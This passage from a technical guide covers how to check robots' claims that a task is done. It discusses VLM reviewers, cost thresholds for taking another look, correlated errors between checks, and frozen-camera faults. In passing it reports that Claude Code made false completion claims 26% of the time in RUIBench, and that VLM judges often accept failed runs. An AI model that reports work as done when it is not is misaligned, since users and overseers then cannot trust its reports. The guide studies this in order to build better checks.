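The resulting dataset has more than 36,000 examples, balanced between successes and failures, each with an explanation generated by a larger VLM. The researchers used it to train Guardian, a reviewer based on the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL3. Guardian checks a plan before the robot starts and then compares images from before and after each step.

Guardian judged 77% to 86% of the steps correctly on three sets of real recordings outside its training data. GPT-4o, without special training, scored 77% to 80%. Such results can transfer badly to new data. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) reported that another trained detector reached 90% accuracy on their own simulated data and, after some further training, 74% on real data. When Pacaud and colleagues ran the released model on their three sets, it scored 43% to 53%.

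Across four test sets, Guardian correctly classified 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones. It detected 96% of the failures in which nothing had changed, but only 61% of those in which the robot handled the right object and left it in the wrong state or place, such as a mug balanced on the rim of the sink.

In a sample of Guardian's written explanations, 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the dataset, began with a wrong description of the images. Better evidence may therefore help more than longer reasoning. Guardian's accuracy on steps was 83% with several camera views and 72% with one. Writing out its reasoning before the verdict took 4.3 seconds and made it only one or two points more accurate than a version that had learned from the explanations but gave its verdict directly, in 0.7 seconds.

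Pacaud and colleagues then used Guardian during execution. If it rejected a plan or a step, the robot received its explanation and could try again up to three times. On ten unfamiliar tasks in the RLBench simulator, with 100 attempts at each, the average success rate was 0.45 without a reviewer, 0.49 with the original InternVL3 model and 0.54 with Guardian. These rates measure the combined effect of checking plans, checking steps and retrying, not how often the robot falsely reported success.

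On a real robot arm, the original model did some harm. The table adds up the results for three tasks: putting food in a box, arranging fruit and stacking cups. In half of the trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one.

| Reviewer | Successes without interference (of 60) | Successes with interference (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| InternVL3 without failure training | 28 | 25 |
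| Guardian | 44 | 38 |

Without interference, adding the untrained reviewer reduced successes on all three tasks, for example from 15 to 12 of 20 when putting food in the box. The total drop, from 34 to 28, is small enough to be chance. Pacaud and colleagues attribute it to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. When the reviewer rejects a good step, the robot repeats it and can undo finished work. With interference, the robot failed so often without a reviewer that even a poor one helped.

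A reviewer that helps with an unreliable robot can be a nuisance with a reliable one. Suppose a robot makes 100 completion claims and 26 are false, as with Claude Code in *RUIBench*. If a reviewer has Guardian's error rates and its errors are independent of the robot's, it accepts 67 true claims and six false ones. The false share of accepted claims falls from 26% to about 8%, and about a quarter of the rejections are wrong. As with a detector, the share of wrong rejections rises when the robot makes fewer errors. If only five of the 100 claims were false, about 70% of the rejections would be wrong.

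## Decide what to do when a check disagrees

When a check disagrees with a report, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Suppose the kitchen robot reports that the mug is in the sink, but the depth camera finds no mug there. The robot should usually find out which source is wrong before repeating the task, as long as the mistake this might prevent is serious enough to justify the extra checking. If the report was true, repeating the task may undo finished work, as happened when an untrained reviewer rejected good steps in the Guardian tests. If it was false, a blind retry may not help, since automatic retries in *RUIBench* rarely recovered a failed grasp.

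### Responses from cheap to expensive

The costs in this table are illustrative.

| Response | Cost | When it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | 1 second | A hand passed in front of the camera | Steam or glare is still there |
| Move the camera | 10 seconds | The tap hides the mug | The VLM mistakes a steel bowl for the sink |
| Use another sensor | 10 seconds | Depth fails on polished steel | The other sensor can't measure this property |
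| Test by touch | 30 seconds | No camera gives a clear view | The touch could knock the mug over |
| Ask a person | A minute of someone's attention | Only the person knows which mug they meant | The person can't see the sink |
| Stop | 10 minutes | Carrying on could cause harm | The robot is holding something dangerous |
| Report the claim as unconfirmed | The person has to check | No other response is worth its cost | The person needs the answer now |

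The order of the checks can change. A force reading already in the log takes almost no effort to check, so the robot should use it before moving the camera. Touch can also be the most direct test. *When to Make a Decision* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch the empty boxes and can find them by lifting each one.

Asking a person can settle what they want, but it may not help with something the robot has never seen. If the robot has seen only one of two mugs, it won't know to ask which one the person meant. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) therefore has the robot change its view first, then decide whether the remaining doubt is about the scene or the person's intention.

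### Why neither the sensor nor the majority should always win

A sensor can be wrong when it disagrees with the robot's report. Depth readings are unreliable in a polished steel sink, for example, so a robot that always trusted its depth camera over its report might search the counter for a mug that is in the sink, where it said it was. Always trusting the sensor also doesn't cover cases where two sensors disagree.

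Even an accurate reading can have two explanations. *Open-World Law-to-Action* (Mabrok, 2026) studied simulated robots that open doors and drawers by combining a VLM's description with touch. If a drawer doesn't move, it may be jammed or held by a catch the robot hasn't noticed. Mabrok proves that pulling harder or more often can't distinguish between these explanations, because the drawer stays shut in either case. Once the robot had ruled out everything it knew about, the estimated probability of an unseen catch was still 84%. A robot that treated touch as conclusive would wrongly report most of these drawers as jammed.

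Majority voting fails when several sources share a fault. Suppose steam on the wrist camera causes both the VLM and the detector to place the mug in the sink, and the scene graph stores the detector's result. The wrist force sensor still measures the mug's weight, because the mug is hanging from the gripper. The vote is three to one for the sink, but all three votes come from the same bad image.

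### When another look is worth its cost

A better rule compares costs. Let p be the probability that the claim is false, c the cost of another look, and m the cost of acting on a false claim. If the robot looks, it pays c. If it acts without looking, it pays nothing when the claim is true. When the claim is false, it pays m for the mistake and then c as well, because it has to look anyway to put things right. Looking is cheaper on average if c is less than p × (c + m), so the robot should look again when

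p > c / (c + m)

If another look takes 10 seconds and a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the threshold for looking again is 10 / (10 + 600), or about 1.6%. In *RUIBench*, 26% of Claude Code's completion claims were false, about 16 times this threshold. A robot with that rate of false claims should look again every time before it reports a task complete, even when no check has disagreed.

The threshold rises when mistakes do little harm or when pausing is dangerous. Suppose the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, and pausing for 10 seconds to look creates a 1% chance that someone bumps the arm and gets burned. If the developer counts a burn as 10 lost hours, the risk adds 360 lost seconds to the 10 spent pausing.

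| Situation | Cost of a look | Cost of a mistake | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug may be on the rim of the sink | 10 s | 10 min | 1.6% |
| A mistake costs only a quick retry | 10 s | 30 s | 25% |
| The robot holds hot oil while it looks | 370 s | 10 min | 38% |
| The same, but the mistake would also burn someone | 370 s | 10 h | 1.0% |

Stopping is therefore not always safe. In the third row, the robot should usually put the pan down somewhere known to be clear. It can then look again with little risk.

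The rule assumes that another look always reveals a false claim. If another look reveals only a share r of false claims, the threshold becomes c / [r × (c + m)]. In Mabrok's simulated kitchens, when the VLM had missed a part, one more look revealed it only 28% of the time. At that rate, the threshold in the first row would rise from 1.6% to 5.9%.

Mabrok's robot uses a similar rule, with losses measured as reductions in the chance of success. It looks again when the probability that it has missed a problem exceeds about 20%. Before the robot pulls on a drawer, the probability of an unseen catch is just below this threshold. One failed pull raises it to 37%, so the robot looks again. In mixed scenes, a second look raised completed tasks from 284 to 329 of 366. But a slow answer can arrive too late to be useful, so in a 30-second task with a VLM that takes 10 seconds to respond, the threshold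 rises to 58% if the robot waits 10 seconds before asking.

The same calculation shows when to stop gathering evidence. In this example, which uses invented error rates, the robot's report about the mug starts with a 26% chance of being false.

| New evidence | Chance of this result if the mug is in the sink | Chance if it isn't | Probability that the report is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 26% |
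| The depth camera finds no mug | 20% | 90% | 61% |
| From a new angle, the detector finds a mug in the sink | 95% | 10% | 14% |
| The gripper touches something mug-sized there | 95% | 5% | 0.9% |

After the detector's result, two of the three sources support the report, and a majority rule would accept it with a 14% chance of error. The cost rule requires another test, and only the touch brings the chance of error below 1.6%. These figures hold only if the checks' errors are independent.

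### When to ask a person

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a robot that has failed and must choose a repair. In the simulated tasks, the robot loses 1 unit for making a repair, another 10 if the repair is wrong, and 3 for asking a question. A scripted person gives the right cause 80% of the time, a vague answer 15% and a wrong one 5%. Under these conditions, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 82% if the robot loses only 1 unit for a question and falls to 24% if it loses 6. If it loses 10, it should never ask.

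None of the six small open VLMs in the study followed this pattern. Three generated a question after every failure, regardless of the penalty for asking, and one did so in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence also did not predict whether they were right. A developer should therefore measure how often a model's diagnoses are correct and set the threshold for asking in software, rather than leaving that decision to the model.

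The robot may already have the data needed to resolve the disagreement. A classifier using force data identified why an object had slipped from the gripper in 99% of cases, while no image-based classifier exceeded 55%. Part of this gap arises because the simulation varied weight, friction and grip strength without showing them in the images. When Pathak and Krishna gave the VLMs the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. For four models, reading these data at a penalty of 0.5 units was the best choice once the penalty for asking a question was 6 or more.

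One answer from a scripted person raised the accuracy of four models from 40% or less to between 70% and 81%. But that answer named the cause in almost the same words as the model's list of options. When the person instead described what they saw, such as the object sliding out of the fingers, accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one model and from 77% to 48% for another.

The two models that Pathak and Krishna studied most closely never produced an open question about what had gone wrong. Their questions mostly gave the person a particular cause to confirm or rule out, usually one the model already favoured. For the mug, "Where is the mug?" is a better question than "The mug is in the sink, isn't it?" because it doesn't suggest an answer.

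### VAP-TAMP: check, act and check again

The VAP-TAMP system builds several of these responses into a robot's plan. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot with one arm and a wrist camera. The robot first builds a scene graph, and a planner turns the person's request into a sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and effects, which should hold afterwards. Before the robot picks up a cup, for example, the cup must be on the table and within reach, and the gripper must be empty. Afterwards, the robot should be holding the cup.

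Each action goes through this loop:

1. **Verify the preconditions.** The robot takes an image and asks a VLM five versions of the same yes-or-no question about each precondition, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?" The majority answer counts.
2. **Judge the view.** If the five answers agree, the software asks the VLM whether the image shows enough to decide. If it does, the software accepts the answer.
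3. **Choose another viewpoint.** If the answers conflict or the view is inadequate, the VLM picks a direction, such as left, above or closer. The robot moves, takes a new image and asks again, up to a fixed limit.
4. **Act.** If every precondition holds, the robot carries out the action and adds the expected effects to the graph.
5. **Verify the effects.** The robot repeats the questions and changes of viewpoint for each condition that the action should have made true.
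6. **Correct the graph and make a new plan.** If any precondition or effect is false, the software corrects the graph and plans again from there. This is similar to how *VLM-DEWM* uses its discrepancy report.

In step 3, when the robot reaches its limit on viewpoints, the software returns the latest majority answer even if the five answers still conflict. An unresolved condition therefore enters the plan as true or false. For a report to a person, the software should return "unconfirmed" in that case.

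The effects check covers only the action's intended effects, so it would miss a glass knocked over along the way. The VLM also uses an image, rather than the finger gap, to check whether the gripper is empty.

### What the VAP-TAMP tests show

Oloo and colleagues ran 100 trials on the real robot, 25 for each of four tasks: moving a cup to another room, cutting a lemon, storing firewood and shelving a plate. In 72 of them, something unexpected happened, such as a dropped object or a person moving something. VAP-TAMP completed 88% of the trials. OK-Robot, which also uses a VLM to handle surprises but doesn't seek better views, completed 76%, and COWP, which plans tasks without planning the arm's movements, completed 69%. These systems differ in several ways, so the 12-point lead over OK-Robot doesn't isolate the effect of moving the camera.

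In a separate comparison, a robot needed an average of 4.35 views when it visited a fixed set of positions around the object, and fewer when the VLM picked the direction.

In simulation, the researchers made actions fail at set rates, including half of all grasps and cuts, and removed one stage of checking at a time.

| Checks | Average success over five tasks |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | 66.5% |
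| Effects only | 53.0% |
| Preconditions only | 41.5% |

Effects checks contributed more because most of the planned failures occurred during the action. On one task, retrieving bottles, checking effects alone did better than using both (93.8% against 90.0%). The camera stayed fixed relative to the robot's base in these simulations, so they don't test active viewpoint selection. Neither the real nor the simulated trials measured how often the robot falsely reported success. Oloo and colleagues also didn't compare five questions with one.

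### Why five questions are not five witnesses

Five answers from one model about one image can share the same error. Suppose a single answer is wrong 20% of the time. If the five errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 6% of the time. Now suppose the overall error rate is still 20%, but 10% of images mislead the model however the developer words the question, perhaps because the tap hides the mug. If the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong 11% of the time, and asking more questions can't bring this below 10%.

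Consistent answers can show that a model makes little use of the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, asked medical VLMs reworded questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B was the most consistent of three models in one comparison, changing its answer only 9.4% of the time. But when the researchers replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, it still gave the same answer 85.0% of the time. The smaller MedGemma-4B changed its answer to reworded questions more often (18.2%) but gave the same answer to the blank image less often (66.4%).

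A robot's developer can run the same test by giving the VLM a blank image. If it still answers that the mug is in the sink, its answer probably comes from the instruction and its language prior. Conflicting answers to differently worded questions are more informative, because they show that the wording affects the answer when it shouldn't. VAP-TAMP makes good use of such conflicts by taking another view.

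A new viewpoint can correct errors caused by a blocked view or glare, but not errors in what the VLM classifies as a sink. The same VLM also judges whether a view is good enough, so a confident mistake can prevent the robot from looking again.

### More views can make a description worse

*More Views, More Problems?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2026) tested whether more views improve a VLM's descriptions. A robot arm photographed real tools and 3D-printed copies from above and from many other angles. A VLM described each image, and the researchers scored the descriptions against correct ones.

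The best single view improved on the view from above for up to 70% of the real objects. From one angle, for example, the model correctly identified metal tweezers that it had called tongs from above. But the researchers chose the best view using the correct descriptions, which a working robot wouldn't have.

The average score over all views was often lower than the score for the view from above, because it included many poor angles. When GPT-4.1 combined the descriptions into one, the result usually scored higher than this average, but not higher than the best view. Combining was least reliable on the printed copies, which lack the colour and texture of real tools. In one case, GPT-4.1 combined several poor descriptions of a wing nut into a "Black three-blade boat propeller".

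These results show that a robot shouldn't give every view equal weight. If the tap hides the mug in three images and a fourth clearly shows it on the rim, the robot should rely on the fourth. The results don't contradict VAP-TAMP, which moves the camera to answer one yes-or-no question and uses the latest image instead of combining all of them.

Too much information in a single image can also make a VLM less accurate. In *TrySee*, Hofele, Trapp and colleagues (2026) gave a VLM images with coloured masks over the objects and asked it whether an action had worked. The VLM was right 82% of the time when it received all the masks and 91% when it could request only the ones it needed. The difference was largest in an aircraft cockpit full of controls, where accuracy rose from 61% to 80.5%. People had drawn the masks by hand for four of the five tasks, so a real detector's mistakes would probably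 lower these figures.

### False alarms over a long task

A small false-alarm rate adds up over a long task. If each check wrongly rejects a true claim 3% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 50 checks produce at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

More than three-quarters of faultless runs would therefore be interrupted. To keep this share to 5%, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

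The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds. Fifty checks produce 1.5 false alarms on average, which take up 15 seconds if the robot responds to each with a 10-second look, but 15 minutes if it stops for 10 minutes each time. So the robot should take a quick look first and stop only if this second check also disagrees with the report. If the second check repeats 10% of the false alarms, the robot stops in only 14% of faultless runs. However, requiring both checks to disagree means the robot misses more real errors. If each check catches 90% of them and the two checks miss errors independently, the robot stops for only 81%.

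A second image from the same position may repeat the first false alarm. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) added errors to a detector that told a robot's planner when each step was complete. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of completion did far more harm than missed completions, probably because the planner moved on too early. Hu and colleagues warn that they added each error independently, so a later check could usually correct a missed completion. A real detector might repeat the same mistake for a long time.

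Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a VLM and a second detector together caught every failure, but their combined false-alarm rate rose to 13%. The VLM raised many more false alarms when given a single image than when given a video. For example, it classified a robot closing a box as failing because the lids weren't yet folded in the one image it was given.

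Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm makes it stop and start over. In simplified form,

affordable false-alarm rate = failures per success × share of failures caught × time saved per caught failure / cost of a false alarm

Suppose a robot fails in 10% of its runs and an ideal detector catches every failure. If each catch saves two minutes and each false alarm wastes eight, the detector saves time overall only if it raises false alarms in fewer than about 2.8% of successful runs. In the researchers' simulated tasks, the limit for an ideal detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. With 50 checks in a run, staying within that limit would require a false alarm rate of about 0.04% to 0.07% per check. One monitor, set to raise false alarms in 5% of successful runs, did worse than never intervening.

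Every failure in these tests was a timeout, so stopping early saved only the remaining time. More false alarms would be acceptable in a robot that might break a glass or hurt someone.

An alarm is also useful only if the robot can still do something about the problem. In one set of 66 failures, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulation to earlier moments and let the robot try again from there. They counted a failure as recoverable if the robot had at least a 50% chance of success from any of those moments. On that basis, 14 failures were recoverable if the robot just carried on, and 34 if it could also use a fixed recovery movement. In other conditions, the same movement made recovery less likely.

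### Wording the final report

Some claims may still be uncertain after these responses. In its final report, the robot should say which claims it measured, which it inferred and which it didn't check. It should also mention any disagreement that could matter to the person.

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Measured | "At 2:05, the depth camera measured the mug below the rim of the sink." |
| Inferred | "I think it's the mug you meant, because it was the only blue one I saw." |
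| Disputed | "The first depth image showed no mug, but a second view and a touch test found one." |
| Unchecked | "I didn't check whether anything fell on the floor." |

The log should keep the rejected reading, its time, the robot's response and the result. If the robot overwrites the first depth image after the second check passes, nobody can see that there was a conflict. Developers can also use these records to count how often each source was wrong, and replace invented error rates like the ones above with measured ones.

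It's less clear whether people will act on this wording. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people to answer eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of the reasoning, or colours marking uncertain words.

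No format made people's answers more accurate. Word-level marking raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Step-by-step scores led people to open a linked source on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest people may have judged the answer from the scores instead of checking it elsewhere. They also cite an earlier study in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

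These were written medical answers with scores from the AI model, not from sensor tests, so people may respond differently to a robot. Still, a detailed list of measured claims could make someone less likely to look for themselves. A robot that hasn't checked the floor could state the most important gap first and ask for a specific action: "Please look for broken glass before you walk in. I didn't check the floor. The mug is in the sink." Developers should test this wording by counting how many users look at the floor.

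## Measure whether the checks fail together

Two checks that each miss 5% of false claims might together miss 0.25% of them, or the full 5%. It depends on whether they miss the same claims, so a developer can't work it out from the two error rates alone. For two checks with miss rates p and q,

P(both miss) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between their errors. To calculate it, the developer gives each check a 1 for every false claim it misses and a 0 for every one it catches, then correlates the two columns. The first term, pq, is the chance of a joint miss if the errors are independent. The second term is the addition from shared errors. With 5% for each check, the formula gives:

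| Error correlation (r) | Both checks miss | Chance that the second check also misses an error the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the two checks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses about ten times as many false claims as it would if the errors were independent. The second check then catches only about half of the false claims the first misses.

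The last column is easier to interpret than r, because r can't reach 1 when the two miss rates differ. If one check misses 5% of false claims and the other misses 20%, r can't exceed about 0.46, even if the weaker check misses every claim the stronger one misses.

The earlier calculation for an object detector assumed that its errors were independent of the robot's. A robot named 1,000 objects, 100 of them absent, and the detector wrongly confirmed 20 of those 100. Now suppose most of the robot's false claims come from lookalikes, such as a steel jug that its VLM calls a kettle, and the detector makes the same mistake in 60% of them.

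| | Independent errors | Shared lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 837 | 837 |
| False claims accepted | 20 | 60 |
| False share of accepted claims | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 44% | 61% |

The check now cuts the original 10% false share by only about a third. An ordinary detector test wouldn't reveal this, because the detector might still wrongly box only 20% of random absent objects. The developer would see the 60% rate only by testing the detector on objects that this VLM has falsely reported.

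Lookalikes are a realistic concern. *Self-prediction residuals* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied VLMs that draw a box around the object matching a description. When the box was wrong, it covered another labelled object 73% of the time. Asking again with an altered image often didn't help. In four Qwen models, between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in the same place under all seven alterations.

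### Precedents in software and aviation

Engineers met this problem long before VLMs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter accepts the majority output. The method relies on the programs failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

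Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest passed more than 99% of the tests. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Even if each program had independently failed 1% of the tests, the chance of eight failing together on at least one of a million tests would be about one in 5,000.

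The students had not worked together, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest. Two checks that share no components can therefore still make correlated errors, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half of a robot's false claims concern glass mugs and half concern ceramic ones. Each check misses 30% of the false claims about glass and 2% of those about ceramic, and the two checks' errors are independent within each group. Each check misses 16% overall, so a developer who multiplied the averages would expect both checks to miss the same 2.6% of false claims. Both actually miss 4.5%, and nearly all of those claims are about glass.

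An aircraft accident shows how two physical sensors can fail from one cause. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways took off from Perpignan as flight 888T to check its systems before it was returned to its owner. According to *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, two of its angle-of-attack sensors got stuck during level flight and stayed stuck until the end of the flight. These sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wing, which the aircraft needs for its stall protection. The crew later tested that protection at low altitude and lost control. All seven people on board died.

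FlightGlobal reported that at least two of the three sensors failed for the same reason. Maintenance staff had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without protecting the sensors, and water inside them froze at cruising altitude. The two sensors had stuck at the same value, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. Checking whether their readings changed as the aircraft slowed down could have revealed it in both.

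### Shared errors between models

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how much extra evidence several VLMs provide by asking 17 models from eight families more than 20,000 questions about photographs. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Bugaud calculated from the full pattern of correlations that the 17 models had the voting power of only 2.86 independent ones. A vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.7%, while the best single model scored 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong.

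A common formula for the worth of n sources with the same average correlation is

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

For Bugaud's models, r averages about 0.55, and this formula gives only 1.7. Adding more sources can't raise the result above 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.2, a thousand checks are worth no more than five independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten language models judging written answers were worth only 3.51 independent judges, even though their errors had an average correlation of 0.206.

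More accurate models can be more likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Upgrading both the robot's VLM and its reviewer could therefore reduce the total number of errors while increasing the share that both make.

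A different model can still be a better check than a second call to the same model. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, had GPT-6.1 click on named items in 260 screenshots. It missed the target in 23. They compared each click with a second one, from either GPT-6.1 or Gemini 3.8, and flagged the pair if the two clicks were too far apart. The table's counts of correct clicks come from the published percentages.

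| Second click | Wrong clicks flagged (of 23) | Correct clicks flagged (of 237) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, standard distance limit | 4 (17%) | 7 |
| Gemini 3.8, standard distance limit | 14 (61%) | 23 |
| GPT-6.1, limit set to flag 18 clicks in total | 6 (26%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8, limit set to flag 18 clicks in total | 9 (39%) | 9 |

The first two rows exaggerate Gemini's advantage, because Gemini also disagreed more often with correct clicks. When both alarms flag the same number of clicks, the gap shrinks from ten errors to three. In 39% of GPT-6.1's errors, Gemini chose the same wrong point, so comparing the two could not catch those errors.

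New information also helped. When the models refined every click on an enlarged part of the screenshot, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught half of its remaining errors. A second model helped much less with overlooked objects. In three of four image collections, one call to another model found at most 9% of the objects that GPT-6.1 had missed three times in a row.

Sometimes the evidence against a statement is in the same response. In one picture with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 correctly but stated counts that added up to 188. Shi and colleagues found that the model listed every shape correctly in 20 of 50 dense pictures, but stated wrong counts in 19 of those 20. Ordinary software can catch this error by counting the items in the list, but it would miss an object that the model left out of both the list and the counts.

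High confidence doesn't rule out a shared error either. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about and measured how much the model's answer probabilities changed. Across six VLMs and three sets of questions, the probabilities barely changed in 40% to 97% of cases. The models tended to ignore the same images, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between them. Zhang also shows six images that three separately trained VLMs all described wrongly with more than 99% confidence, for example by denying a visible object. Two of the three are Qwen models, and six examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show why agreement between confident models can't replace measuring how often they fail together.

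The blur test can also expose errors that a blank image would miss. In one of Zhang's comparisons, blurring the whole picture left the answer almost unchanged in only 6% of cases, while blurring only the relevant part did so in about 42%. So a VLM might respond to the kitchen as a whole while ignoring the sink. A developer can blur just the sink and see whether the robot still reports a mug in it.

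### How far this applies to robots

All these tests used photographs, screenshots or text, so their correlations shouldn't be used directly in a calculation for a robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is closer to the robot case. It had 13 VLM-based judges decide whether 2,197 recorded robot attempts had succeeded.

They measured overlap as the number of attempts that two judges both got wrong, divided by the number that at least one got wrong. The average was 0.28, and they conclude that the judges mostly fail on different attempts. But independent errors would overlap less. The two best judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, were each wrong on about a quarter of attempts, so their overlap would be about 0.14 if their errors were independent, but it was 0.27. Both were wrong on about 11% of attempts, compared with the 6% expected from independent errors, which gives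 an error correlation of roughly 0.23.

The three best judges were all wrong on the same 134 attempts, about three times as many as expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among them had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone. With independent errors, the vote would have reached about 0.82. On assembly tasks where success depends on contact between small parts, the vote's balanced accuracy was only 0.55, barely better than chance.

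Judges may also share errors because they have the same bias. Two judges that both assume success when the view is unclear will miss the same failures. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the model whose reasoning they analysed tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous. In their review of AI for physical tasks, Li and colleagues report that learned judges tend to accept failures, and cite a VLM observer that marked 61 of 101 failed runs as successful.

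Every judge in *FailBench* used images, although four of its data sources also recorded force or sound. The test therefore doesn't show how often a VLM, a detector, a depth camera and a gripper sensor are wrong about the same claim. A developer has to measure that on the robot.

### Causes that separate checks can share

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several supposedly separate checks wrong at once. Before measuring anything, a developer can trace each check back to its inputs and look for any that the checks share.

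| Shared cause | Example | What it can mislead | Evidence that doesn't share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same frame | Steam on the wrist camera hides the rim of the sink | VLM and detector | Wrist force, or the camera above the counter |
| Pretraining data | Both models learned from photographs in which most steel vessels on a stove are kettles | VLM, detector and second VLM | The object's measured size and weight |
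| Text encoder | It gives "mug without a handle" almost the same code as "mug with a handle" | Detector and text search of stored images | A depth measurement of the mug's outline |
| Calibration | A knock turns the wrist camera by 5°, which shifts points 50 cm away by about 4 cm | Depth check and scene graph | Touching a point whose position is known |
| Map | Someone has moved the table, but the map still has it by the window | Route planner and the check on "I am at the table" | A new distance measurement to the table |
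| Clock | Images carry times two seconds late, so a picture from before the mug fell looks current | Every check that matches images with other readings | A lamp flash that the camera and the robot's log both record |
| Success criterion | "In the sink" covers only horizontal position, so a mug held above the sink passes | Planner, final check and scorer | A person who compares the scene with the original instruction |

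The last cause is a bad definition shared by all the checks, which can make them all give the wrong answer even when every measurement is correct.

The report can also cause checks to fail together. In *VLM-DEWM*, for example, the VLM decides how much weight a new measurement gets in its record. When one VLM answers five versions of a question, the answers share almost everything, including the frame, the training data and the model.

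### A frozen camera

A camera fault is most dangerous when the picture still looks normal. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two faults in robots controlled by VLAs: a blackout, in which the camera sends black images, and a freeze, in which it keeps sending the last image from before the fault. Each robot had one camera on its wrist and another facing the scene, and the fault affected only one of them. The table gives success rates in simulation when the fault began at the start of the task.

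| Fault | VLA π0.5 | VLA GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% to 9.3% for both models | (same range) |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% to 3.6% for both models | (same range) |

With a frozen wrist camera, the robots' commands stayed nearly normal for the first 20 steps. By steps 50 to 79, they had almost no relation to the normal direction of movement. On one set of tasks, GR00T also exceeded a joint's speed limit in 82% of attempts when the wrist camera was frozen, but in only 3% when its image was black.

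Body readings helped the VLAs when an image was black, but much less when it was frozen. On a real arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in nine of ten trials with a black scene camera, five of ten with a frozen scene camera, and none when the wrist camera was black or frozen.

Suh and colleagues tested movement, but the same fault would also affect reports and detectors. Suppose the camera above the counter freezes just after the arm lowers the mug into the sink. The handle then catches on one of the robot's fingers, and the arm carries the mug back out. The VLM reports that the mug is in the sink, the detector finds it there, and depth from the same camera places it below the rim. All three rely on old images, but the joint angles show that the hand has moved 40 cm, and the wrist sensor still measures the mug's weight.

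The joint angles can expose the frozen image even if the robot has no force sensor. The software uses them to calculate where the arm should appear in the picture and rejects the image if the arm isn't there. With a wrist camera, nearly the whole picture should change as the arm moves. Software can also check whether successive images are identical pixel for pixel, because electronic noise makes two live images of a still scene differ slightly. A recent timestamp is weaker evidence, since some software may put a new time on a repeated image.

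If a freeze test fails, the software should mark every check that used the camera as untested, instead of counting each one as a vote against the wrist sensor.

### Count the joint misses

To measure shared errors, a developer needs cases in which the report was false and a record of what each check concluded.

1. **Collect the cases without using the checks to select them.** If the developer keeps only reports that the detector rejected, as *DASH* does with its images, the joint misses disappear from the data.
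2. **Save each check's first verdict.** The robot may later look again or correct the report, but those steps shouldn't overwrite the original result. "Untested" gets its own category.
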